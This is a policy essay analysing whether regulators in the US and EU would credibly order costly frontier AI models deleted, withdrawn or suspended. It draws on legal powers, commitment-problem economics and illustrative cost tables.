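# Rising training costs and the credibility of orders to destroy or withdraw frontier AI models

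## Orders to delete, withdraw or suspend an AI model

Regulators and courts can order an AI developer to delete a model, take it off the market, or stop offering it for a time. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete models since 2019. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to seek the removal of the large general-purpose models that run products such as chatbots. The models in the FTC's first cases were fairly specialised tools, including a face-recognition program for a photo app. Suppose instead that a developer has spent several billion dollars on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and that software firms, hospitals and millions of users now depend on it. A regulator then finds that the developer trained it on unlawful data, or that it gives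 real help to people who want to build weapons. The law may well allow an order to remove the model, but it is much less certain that anyone would issue one. Developers have to guess whether anyone would years ahead, when they decide which data to use and how much testing to pay for.

### Weights, and what an order does to them

Developers train these models by running a very large body of text, images or other data through a network of simulated neurons and repeatedly adjusting the strength of the connections between them to reduce the network's errors. These strengths are numbers called weights. A large model can have hundreds of billions of them, and together they determine its output for any given input. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) treats the weights as the main asset that the training money buys, because anyone who holds them can largely reproduce the model's abilities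 without paying to train it again. The article cites training cost estimates of about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

Developers cannot easily remove part of the training data from a model once it has been trained. LaLonde, in *Explaining model disgorgement*, compares the attempt to recovering the butter from a baked cake. Deleting the data set does not change the model's weights, which still reflect the data and can sometimes reproduce passages of it word for word. The developer can retrain without the offending material, but this becomes less practical as models grow. It can also try "unlearning", a set of techniques for reducing the influence of particular data on a trained model, which LaLonde describes as a novel area of research. An order that covers only the data can therefore leave a company with most of the benefit it wanted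 from the data, which is the main argument for orders that cover the model.

Orders that end a model's existence or use, as opposed to fines or required repairs, can be grouped as destructive remedies, though they vary in severity. A deletion order requires the developer to erase the weights, and sometimes also the training data and any models derived from them. Lawyers also call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over the profits of their wrongdoing. A withdrawal takes the model off the market but lets the developer keep the weights. A suspension is a withdrawal that lasts until the developer meets stated conditions, such as repairing a safeguard or obtaining a licence.

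If a regulator withdraws or suspends a model by mistake, it can lift the order and the developer can put the same weights back into service, though the developer will have lost revenue and may have lost customers. Deletion can't be reversed once the last copy is gone. The developer can train a substitute at its replacement cost, meaning the current cost of building an equally able model, which may differ greatly from the original cost. Even then, as LaLonde points out, each retraining can produce different behaviour, so products that customers built around the old model may not work with the new one. Deletion is also hard to verify because weights are files with backups, and the model can be restored from any backup the order misses, just as it could after a withdrawal.

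### Powers in the United States

No US statute mentions model deletion. Wilf-Townsend bases the FTC's authority on two provisions of the FTC Act: section 5, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and section 13(b), which lets the agency ask a court for a permanent injunction. The court weighs the parties' interests and the public interest. A private plaintiff would normally have to prove an injury that money could not repair, but the FTC does not. Goland (2024), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, traces deletion orders to the FTC's broad authority to grant relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". In 2021 the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) does not authorise retrospective money awards. Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion should remain available after that ruling, since it involves no money and only restrains future use.

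The argument has had little testing, because the FTC resolves privacy matters almost entirely through settlements, and as of 2025 no court had ruled on when deletion is justified. Since the first order, against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, the FTC's deletion orders have typically covered any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, and it applies regardless of how much the data contributed to the model or what the model is worth. In a contested case, however, a judge balancing interests would have to consider the model's value and the people who use it. Small companies have mostly preferred to settle, but the owner of a frontier model would have strong reason to make the FTC go to court.

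Copyright law offers a more explicit basis. The Copyright Act, reproduced in Justia's *17 U.S.C. § 503* (2024), lets a court impound allegedly infringing copies and the equipment that can reproduce them while a case is pending, on terms the court considers reasonable. At final judgment, the court may order "destruction or other reasonable disposition" (FindLaw's *17 U.S.C. § 503*). The Act lists older equipment such as plates, moulds, master tapes and film negatives, but the list ends with "other articles" that can reproduce the copies. Wilf-Townsend thinks a model plausibly qualifies if users can get it to output protected text verbatim. In its suit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its articles.

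The word "may" matters here. Courts treat destruction as discretionary and apply the ordinary four-part test for a permanent injunction:

- whether the plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury;
- whether money damages would be inadequate;
- whether the balance of hardships between the two sides favours the order;
- whether the order would serve the public interest.

The court weighs a model's cost at the third step, because losing billions is an obvious hardship for the developer, and considers the model's users at the fourth. Neither is decisive, and the court may have little sympathy for a deliberate infringer, but in a copyright case it must consider both before ordering destruction. Impoundment is less severe because the court can return the weights, and the court can order it before the plaintiff has proved its case.

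The Commerce Department can use its export-control powers without any such balancing by a judge beforehand. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for any activity that the department finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has used these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), this Act was the most likely basis for the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable two of its models. That is an inference, since the government had published neither the order nor its legal grounds. Just Security considered the order strikingly broad because it barred access by every foreign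 national, including those living in the United States. An export-control letter does not affect a model's weights, but it can suspend access quickly because the department can act before giving its reasons, or without ever giving them.

State laws on frontier AI do much less to provide for such orders. California's SB 53 relies on civil penalties and contains no power to take a model off the market. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Violations listed in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill include failing to publish required documents, making prohibited statements and breaking the developer's own safety framework. The main provisions of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 similarly concern disclosure and incident reporting, not removing models.

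### Powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that names withdrawal of a general-purpose model as a remedy. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission "may request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask a provider to meet its ordinary obligations or, if an evaluation has already produced a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, to take measures to reduce that risk. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition. A law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), describes withdrawal as a step for "serious cases". That is a sensible prediction of how the Commission will behave, but it is stricter than the article's wording.

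The Commission's requests under Article 93 are backed by fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, when a provider intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Because the Commission cannot shut off a model itself under Article 93, a developer that valued continued sales above the fine could in principle refuse and pay, although it would risk further fines and a very public dispute.

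These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Commission has made clear that it does not want to start with the strongest of them. Its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical compliance dialogues with developers the "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Article 93 also has a dialogue stage, in which a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, places withdrawal and recall at the extreme end of this sequence and doubts that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has the staff for its mandate. Even fewer outside experts can evaluate a frontier model. An office with too few staff and experts could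 request a withdrawal, but it would have trouble assembling the evidence to defend the request in court.

In the Act's definitions, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, "withdrawal" means preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" means getting a system back from the businesses that deploy it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Both definitions cover AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot, but Article 93 applies the same words to the models underneath. Neither word requires anyone to erase weights on its ordinary reading.

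An amendment in July 2026 left Articles 93 and 101 unchanged but added a stronger power. The text, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, puts the AI Office in charge of AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, with some exceptions, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office has the same powers over these systems that European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gives a national product-safety authority. It can order a withdrawal or recall by decision and impose periodic penalties until the company complies. The regulation's list of corrective actions includes "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable".

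This last power does not clearly extend to a model's weights. It concerns the system, and a developer could take down a chatbot while keeping the model that ran it. The 2019 regulation requires corrective action to be proportionate, and it obliges authorities to withdraw a product that presents a serious risk only where no effective measure short of barring it from the market would remove the risk. The amendment adopts the powers by article number but does not cite that last-resort rule, so whether the rule binds the AI Office is debatable. Companies get at least ten working days to respond before a measure is taken, except in urgent cases.

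### Openly released weights

All these remedies depend on somebody still being able to turn the model off. A developer that hosts its model can do this by closing the service, because users send requests to its servers and never hold the weights. The developer gives up this control if it publishes the weights, since anyone can then download, copy and modify them and run the model on their own machines in any country. Erasing the developer's original has no effect on those copies. Theft of the weights would have the same consequence.

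EU legislators acknowledged the difference in a narrow setting, the July 2026 ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. A recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) distinguishes providers that keep effective control of their systems, for instance through a web interface, from those that do not. It also says that corrective measures after misuse must be reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, such as by open-source release.

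A regulator can still act against published weights by pressing websites to remove the download or ordering companies in its jurisdiction to stop running the model commercially. These steps slow the spread of new copies and may matter a great deal for businesses, which are easy to find, but they do little to stop a determined private user. Orders to delete or withdraw a model are therefore effective mainly against models that the developer still hosts. A developer that publishes its weights early puts the model largely beyond a later recall, though the developer can still be fined.

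### The commitment problem

Even when a regulator can remove a hosted model, it may not want to when the time comes. Before training starts, the regulator gains from threatening to remove any unlawful or dangerous model, since a developer who believes the threat will take more care. Once the model is in wide use, the developer has spent the money, some of the harm may already have happened, and removal would hurt customers who did nothing wrong. The regulator may then prefer to fine the developer or have the model repaired. A developer who foresees this will take the threat less seriously from the start. Economists use the terms "time inconsistency" and "commitment problem" for cases like this, where a threat is worth making in advance but not worth carrying out later.

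People who accept this reasoning expect regulators to spare expensive models, and expect the most widely used to become too big to delete, meaning that removing them would harm society more than leaving them in place. Others think a high training cost will not protect a model. Money already spent is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover, so a regulator should consider only what users would lose from now on. That loss may be modest if a competitor's model can do the same work or if the order is a suspension of a few weeks. Wilf-Townsend objects to the remedy itself, arguing that deleting a vast model over a tiny amount of unlawful data would be grossly disproportionate, and that courts should weigh the developer's culpability and look for narrower alternatives first. If that is right, a regulator that declines to delete a frontier model may have made the correct decision, and the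 incentive to obey the law has to come from some other sanction.

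## The case that expensive models will be spared

The expectation that regulators will spare expensive models rests on a result from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that always picks the best policy available can still end up with a poor outcome. One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would be better off with no houses there, and nobody would build any if they were sure the government would never pay for dams and levees. But people know that once the houses are up, protecting them will be worth the money. So they build, and army engineers then put up the levees.

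The general version has two periods. People make choices x₁ and x₂, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and x₁ depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. By the second period, x₁ has already happened, so the government picks the π₂ that is best with x₁ taken as given. A plan made at the start would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁. The two policies are the same only if x₁ does not respond to π₂, or if the response makes no difference to welfare. Kydland and Prescott stress that the officials weigh all the future consequences of their decision and are not short-sighted. They leave out the effect that expectations of the decision had on x₁ because, by then, it is in the past.

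Governments do sometimes keep commitments that they later have reason to break. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy would be to cancel the patent and let everyone use it, but Kydland and Prescott point out that few people would take this idea seriously. Patent law fixes the term in advance, whereas the laws on removing AI models leave far more to the judgement of whoever is in office when a case comes up.

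### The model with numbers

Suppose a regulator announces that it will withdraw any model whose developer breaks a certain rule. The developer then decides whether to comply, which would cost it $500 million in data licences and extra testing. If it breaks the rule, the regulator finds out and compares H, the harm that withdrawal would prevent from then on, with L, what society would lose without the model. The regulator orders withdrawal only if H exceeds L, and otherwise fines the developer $200 million. Withdrawal would cost the developer $4 billion. These figures are invented.

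If H is $3 billion and L is $1 billion, withdrawal leaves society $2 billion better off, so the regulator will go through with it. The developer can work this out too, so it pays $500 million to avoid losing $4 billion, and the regulator never has to issue the order.

Now suppose many more people use the model, so L is $8 billion. Withdrawal would leave society $5 billion worse off, so the regulator imposes only the fine. The developer foresees this, breaks the rule and saves $300 million. Society bears $3 billion of harm that the developer could have prevented for $500 million. If the regulator could have committed itself to withdrawal beforehand, the developer would have complied and nobody would have lost the model.

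H includes only future harm, because withdrawing a model cannot undo past harm. If a developer copied millions of pirated books to train a model, the copying is over by the time a court hears the case, and the remaining harm may be modest. If the model helps people make weapons, most of the harm may be still to come. The argument for expecting leniency is therefore much stronger when the violation is in how the developer gathered its data than when the model has dangerous abilities.

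It also depends on the fine being small. A reliably imposed fine of $1 billion would make the developer comply whatever happened to the model. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) applies the same calculation to copyright, arguing that if the expected penalty is lower than the price of a licence, "misappropriation becomes a rational strategy". It concludes that the remedy has to reach the model itself. Such a remedy would restore the incentive to comply if courts imposed it, but in the $8 billion case they would have the same reasons as the regulator to hold back. A regulator that expects to face other developers later might still accept the loss to protect its reputation, a benefit the numbers above leave out.

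The developer can also change L. It has a strong incentive to sign up customers quickly, since each one makes withdrawal more costly by the time an investigation ends. Litigation gives it years to do so. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) predicted that AI models would be "an integral part of the world economy" before the copyright cases reached the higher courts. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that markets and institutions can adapt to a technology in ways that become very hard to reverse, so the timing of regulation matters as much as its content.

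### Customers and substitutes

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, and users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites one who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within days to bring the model back. In a post quoted by Futurism, he called it "a mistake" to suddenly drop models that people relied on in their work. By 12 August every paying user had GPT-4o back by default, and Willison (2025) records Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

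These users still wanted the old model even though they had a newer one from the same company. A regulator that withdrew a model with no successor ready would presumably face a stronger reaction. But OpenAI was trying to retain paying subscribers, which is not a regulator's concern. Most of its business customers also had no part in the protest. Willison notes that the change did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to call a model.

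The attachment also faded. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That percentage may understate the remaining attachment, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users and the figure appears to count everyone. Even so, OpenAI was able to withdraw the model six months after its attempt to do so overnight had failed. Some of the protesters had asked for more time to move their work across, and a regulator could give the same notice if the danger allowed it.

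Businesses that build products on a model have more to change if it is withdrawn, because they have tested their software against its particular behaviour and may have promised their own customers a certain level of service. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) confirms that retraining a model this large is not an easy solution. These businesses also have few other suppliers to choose from, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten firms in the United States that produce frontier systems.

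Customers can prepare, however, and the US government gave them a reason to in June 2026, when its export-control order led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid, a Deutsche Bank strategist, says in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. Axios expected businesses to add regulation to their reasons for using several suppliers. In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, Hengesbaugh advised companies to plan for a model in their workflow becoming unavailable. If many of them do, each suspension makes the next one less harmful to society, and L falls.

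### Government, the military and China

A government that uses a model has its own reason to keep it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a chain of reliance in which society depends on governments and governments depend on the AI laboratories. President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their personnel depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

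The clause is aimed at vendors, and a federal withdrawal order would come with the federal government's knowledge. But an order from a foreign regulator, or from a court hearing a private copyright claim, might require the developer to disable a model that it had promised the Pentagon to keep running. The memorandum does not override the law, so the court could insist, but the government would have a strong reason to ask it not to.

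The memorandum's rules on government purchasing also illustrate the commitment problem. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where the relationship is "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security". A vendor that an agency badly needs therefore has much more reason to hope for a waiver than one it can replace.

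In his essay for *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States is a major customer of a technology it "cannot easily walk away from". But he also describes a way to limit this dependence, which is to bring in several rival vendors quickly so that none becomes indispensable. The Pentagon had already tried to drop one vendor, Anthropic. After the company refused to remove contract terms against the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and turned to others. Losing all frontier models would harm the military, but military use protects a particular model only while the alternatives are worse.

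The June suspension also came a week after the memorandum. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government had forced Anthropic to do to American allies what the memorandum forbids any vendor to do to the United States. Many allied governments were using one of the disabled models, Mythos, to find security flaws in critical systems. Their dependence did not prevent the order, perhaps because officials in Washington gave losses abroad less weight than losses at home. When L is used to predict an order, it should measure the loss as the deciding official sees it.

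Withdrawing a leading model could also weaken the United States in its rivalry with China, a loss that no individual customer bears. If an American regulator withdraws one, users may move to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and no American agency can switch those off. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, told Axios that the threat of losing access was "a big advantage to open models". In May 2026, according to the news site TensorFeed, Trump called off the signing of an order on reviewing AI models, saying he did not want a "blocker" in a race that the United States was leading. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the order he signed in June expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval of new models. These decisions are good evidence that competition with China makes officials reluctant to regulate in advance. They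 are weaker evidence that it makes officials reluctant to withdraw models, since the same administration suspended Anthropic's models days after the June signing.

### When several developers share a flaw

Customers of a withdrawn model can often switch to a competitor's, but not if the competitors have broken the same rule and the regulator orders their models withdrawn too. This could easily happen with training data if several developers have copied the same books and websites.

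Economists have studied the equivalent problem in banking. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) argues that when one bank fails, healthy banks can buy it, so the regulator does not have to rescue it. When many fail at once, there are too few buyers, and the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have an incentive to take the same risks as each other. The incentive is stronger for small banks, which could not count on a rescue if they failed alone.

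Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, a central bank rescues struggling banks mainly by cutting interest rates, which affects the whole economy and does substantial harm regardless of how many banks need rescuing. The central bank will not accept that harm to save a few banks, but it will when most of the sector is in trouble. Each bank's best choice therefore depends on what the others do, and it becomes "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles". Breaking up the large banks would not help in this model, because the trouble comes from many banks taking the same risk, whatever their size.

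Neither paper is about AI, and applying them to models extends banking theory. Suppose three developers have trained on the same unlawful data, and withdrawing any one model would prevent $3 billion of harm. Withdrawing one costs society $1 billion, because its customers move to the other two. Withdrawing all three prevents $9 billion of harm but costs, say, $24 billion, because customers have no other model to switch to. So the regulator will not withdraw all three. A developer deciding whether to use the data may then feel safer if its rivals are using it too.

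This argument has a gap, though, because the regulator could still gain $2 billion by withdrawing a single model. *Let the Worst One Fail* applies this idea to banks, proposing that the government support the best performers and close or merge the worst. Because the government is willing to carry out this threat, banks try not to finish last. An AI regulator could likewise withdraw the most careless developer's model and fine the rest. It would need a defensible way to rank developers, which is plausible for safeguards against misuse but harder when they have all copied the same library. The remaining developers would also need enough computing capacity to serve the withdrawn model's customers.

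Anthropic made the shared-flaw argument when the government suspended two of its models after learning of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it believed the same technique would draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that applying the standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026). The government left competitors' models alone, which limited the disruption. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic told customers that its other models would stay available too.

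### Companies that are too big to fail

Most public argument about whether AI has become too important to fail concerns companies and their debts. It took off on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips. Asked to confirm that she meant this, she replied "Exactly", according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Altman (Warren, 2026). Friar said guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", but she soon withdrew the idea (AFP, *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea*, 2025). The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal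 bailout.

In a letter of 18 November to Sacks and another official, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren wrote that OpenAI might be entangling itself with the government and the economy to make a rescue unavoidable. Matt Calkins, a software executive, similarly accused OpenAI in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* of making deals with so many partners that they would not want it to fail. Warren put OpenAI's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in a later letter, and noted that partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. These figures show how widely the losses would spread if OpenAI collapsed, but they do not show that it planned this.

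Others reject the comparison with banks. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that failure is normal in Silicon Valley and that the technology industry has no "too big to fail". By 2026 much of the debate had turned to how politicians should respond to a crash. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urged policymakers to prepare to resist demands for rescue, and Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, told Democrats that refusing would help them build a lasting majority. In November Senator Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, warned that banks, insurers and pension funds were financing the expansion through structures that hide who bears the risk. He thinks investors may be counting on a rescue like the one in 2008 and wants Congress to rule it out now. That promise would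 have the same commitment problem as a threat to withdraw a model, because Congress would make it before the crash and decide afterwards whether to keep it.

None of this settles what would happen to a model, because a company can lose one model and stay in business, or go bankrupt while a buyer keeps its models running. The company's fate bears on the model's when a withdrawal would cut revenue so far that the developer could not pay its lenders, because their losses then become part of L. Sparing a model is also politically easier than rescuing a company. A bailout may need public money and a vote in Congress, whereas a regulator can spare a model by choosing a fine, which even senators who have pledged to oppose bailouts could accept.

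### The link between cost and loss

Legal writers come closest to holding this view about models themselves. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) calls deleting a model "an exceptionally harsh remedy" because it throws away all the computing that went into training. Wilf-Townsend's proportionality objection is similar, but it mainly concerns future cases, since the FTC has so far ordered deletion only where it was plausibly proportionate. Both arguments are about what courts should consider, though a judge who accepted them would be less likely to order deletion. The further claim, that developers will foresee this leniency and take less care, comes mainly from the economics of commitment.

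There is little direct evidence that officials hold back because people depend on a model. Perez studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had classified, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the legal authority or technical means to carry it out was missing, so these cases do not show whether officials would have held back if they had been able to act.

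The weakest premise is that L grows with the cost of training. L depends on how many people use the model, how hard it would be for them to switch, and what else is available on the day of the order. It often rises with training costs, because a developer that has spent billions needs many customers to recover the money, and high costs limit the number of competitors those customers could turn to. Debt can strengthen the connection if lenders' losses would spread. But an old, cheap model could have a high L if it is built into hospital software. L could also be low for a very expensive model that is new. Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic disabled in June 2026, was part of the company's most expensive offering ever to run, according to Axios. The government acted three days after its public release, when few customers had had time to build anything on it and they could still go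 back to Anthropic's older models.

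## The case that cost will not protect a model

Because training cost is sunk, a regulator should treat two models the same if they do the same work for the same customers, even if one cost ten times as much to train. In the two-stage model, the loss to society from removal (L) does not include training cost.

Judges and officials, like most people, may still find it hard to ignore what a model cost to train. The complaint in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* about wasted computing is about money already spent. It has some force because somebody may have to pay for that computing again, but the relevant figure is then today's price. Past spending also matters indirectly, because developers who expect to lose models arbitrarily will invest less in new ones, just as inventors would if governments cancelled patents. This worry is greatest where the rule is vague or the regulator often makes mistakes.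 A developer that can keep its model by obeying a clear rule has little reason to invest less.

### Four measures of what a model costs

The cost of the final training run, which produces the weights the developer releases, is the smallest of the usual figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimated in 2024 that this cost had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year for frontier models, and forecast runs of more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI (2026) now estimates a factor of 3.5 a year. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. A tenfold rise since 2023 is only about a doubling each year, but the chart ends before the large models of the autumn. The largest run could plausibly pass $1 billion in 2027, as Epoch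 forecast, but public estimates had not reached that figure by mid-2026.

Developers spend far more on the research that leads up to the final run than on the run itself. They test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and only about $500 million of it on final runs. They also found that final runs took 12% of research computing spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had published accounts before listing on the stock exchange. Epoch AI estimates, based on press reports of the company's finances, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025. People who say that models cost billions are usually counting this research, much of which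 serves several models.

Anthropic's total computing bill has grown quickly since then. Its S-1 prospectus of 26 October 2026, filed ahead of a public share sale, listed $8.945 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company spent almost another $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they greatly overstate what it costs to make a model.

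Replacement cost is the right figure for L. It should be well below the original research bill because deletion destroys little of what the research bought. The developer keeps its chips and buildings, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. It also keeps its staff, who accounted for 29–49% of development costs in Epoch's 2024 study, as well as its code and any data that the order does not cover. Above all, it knows which experiments worked. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, on the need to be sure "you've algorithmically got the right thing" before committing to a large run, which a developer rebuilding a deleted model has already established.

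Better methods reduce the cost further. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogues 36 training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and says such improvements have together massively reduced the computing needed for a given level of ability. Denain and Wu suggest that a company following the leaders could also reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost, although the three companies they examine offer only weak evidence. MiniMax devoted a high share of its spending to final runs, which fits the idea because a follower needs fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share does not.

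Replacing a model can be harder when the violation concerns data. A developer that trained on pirated books cannot retrain on the same files, so it may have to buy licences or accept a weaker model. However, the licence fees should not count as a loss caused by the order, because the developer would have paid them if it had obeyed the law.

The fourth measure is the revenue the developer loses until it has a substitute. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, a $500 million training run costs less than three days' revenue. The comparison is rough, since the revenue comes from all of Anthropic's models and most of it goes to existing costs. But it suggests that the developer of a popular model would lose much more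 from weeks without sales than from retraining.

Most of that lost revenue is not a loss to society. If a customer moves $1 million of work from Anthropic to OpenAI, OpenAI gains the revenue that Anthropic loses. Society loses only the difference in what the two models are worth to the customer, plus the trouble of switching. An order can therefore hurt a developer badly while costing the public little, which is useful in a penalty.

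### How long a model keeps its lead

Frontier models lose their lead within months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as clearly beating Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on many measures. By 11 November a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, had set a record on Epoch's index of general capability, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A model can stay on sale long after it loses its lead, as GPT-4o did, but most users have chosen other models by the time it is withdrawn.

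Prices show how soon customers can buy the same ability elsewhere. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Across the tests, the price of a fixed score fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest, by 66% in a quarter, just after a model first reached the score.

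These prices are for using models and do not measure the cost of training a replacement. Part of the early price drop may reflect competition cutting into profits. But the price of using another model is what matters to a customer who has lost access to one. A test score is an imperfect guide to whether the substitute will do that customer's particular job.

### The same order at three months and at twelve

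Suppose a developer sells a model for 18 months before retiring it. The model has a fault that causes $300 million of harm a month, and only removing the model would stop the harm. The figures in this example are invented.

After three months, the model is still the best available. If the regulator orders its deletion, customers fall back on the developer's previous model, which is worth $600 million a month less to them. The developer needs four months and $400 million to train a replacement without the fault. Few customers have built much on the model yet, so the disruption of moving in a hurry costs them $200 million.

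After twelve months, the developer has released a successor, and nobody needs to retrain the old model. Customers who still use the old model value it at only $100 million a month more than the alternatives, and they would have lost it in six months anyway. They have built more software on it, so a sudden move costs them $900 million more than a planned one.

| Billions of dollars | Deleted at 3 months | Deleted at 12 months | Deleted at 12 months with its successor |
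|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Value lost to users | 2.4 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Retraining | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Extra cost of a hurried switch | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| **Total loss (L)** | **3.0** | **1.5** | **10.0** |
| **Harm prevented (H)** | **4.5** | **1.8** | **6.6** |

Deleting only the model is worthwhile at either date. The table does not include the original training cost, so doubling it would not change the result. If the replacement also cost twice as much, L at three months would rise to $3.4 billion, still below the $4.5 billion of harm prevented.

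A tenfold rise in the price of retraining would increase L to $6.6 billion and change the result, so rising training costs could protect a model after all. This effect is limited because the developer can decide not to retrain. If a rival is about to release an equally good model, customers can wait for it, and nobody has to spend the $4 billion on retraining.

Delay weakens the case for deletion in this example even though L halves. By the twelfth month, the model can cause only six more months of harm, and the net benefit of the order has fallen from $1.5 billion to $300 million. A developer that can draw out an investigation may leave the regulator with little to gain from deletion.

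### When the order reaches other models

In the table's last column, the order also covers the successor, because the developer built it from the old model and it has the same fault. The successor has more users, no equally good model exists, and the developer needs six months to rebuild. The successor would have stayed on sale for another 16 months, so deleting both models prevents $6.6 billion of harm. But L rises to $10 billion, so a regulator weighing only future effects would leave both models in place.

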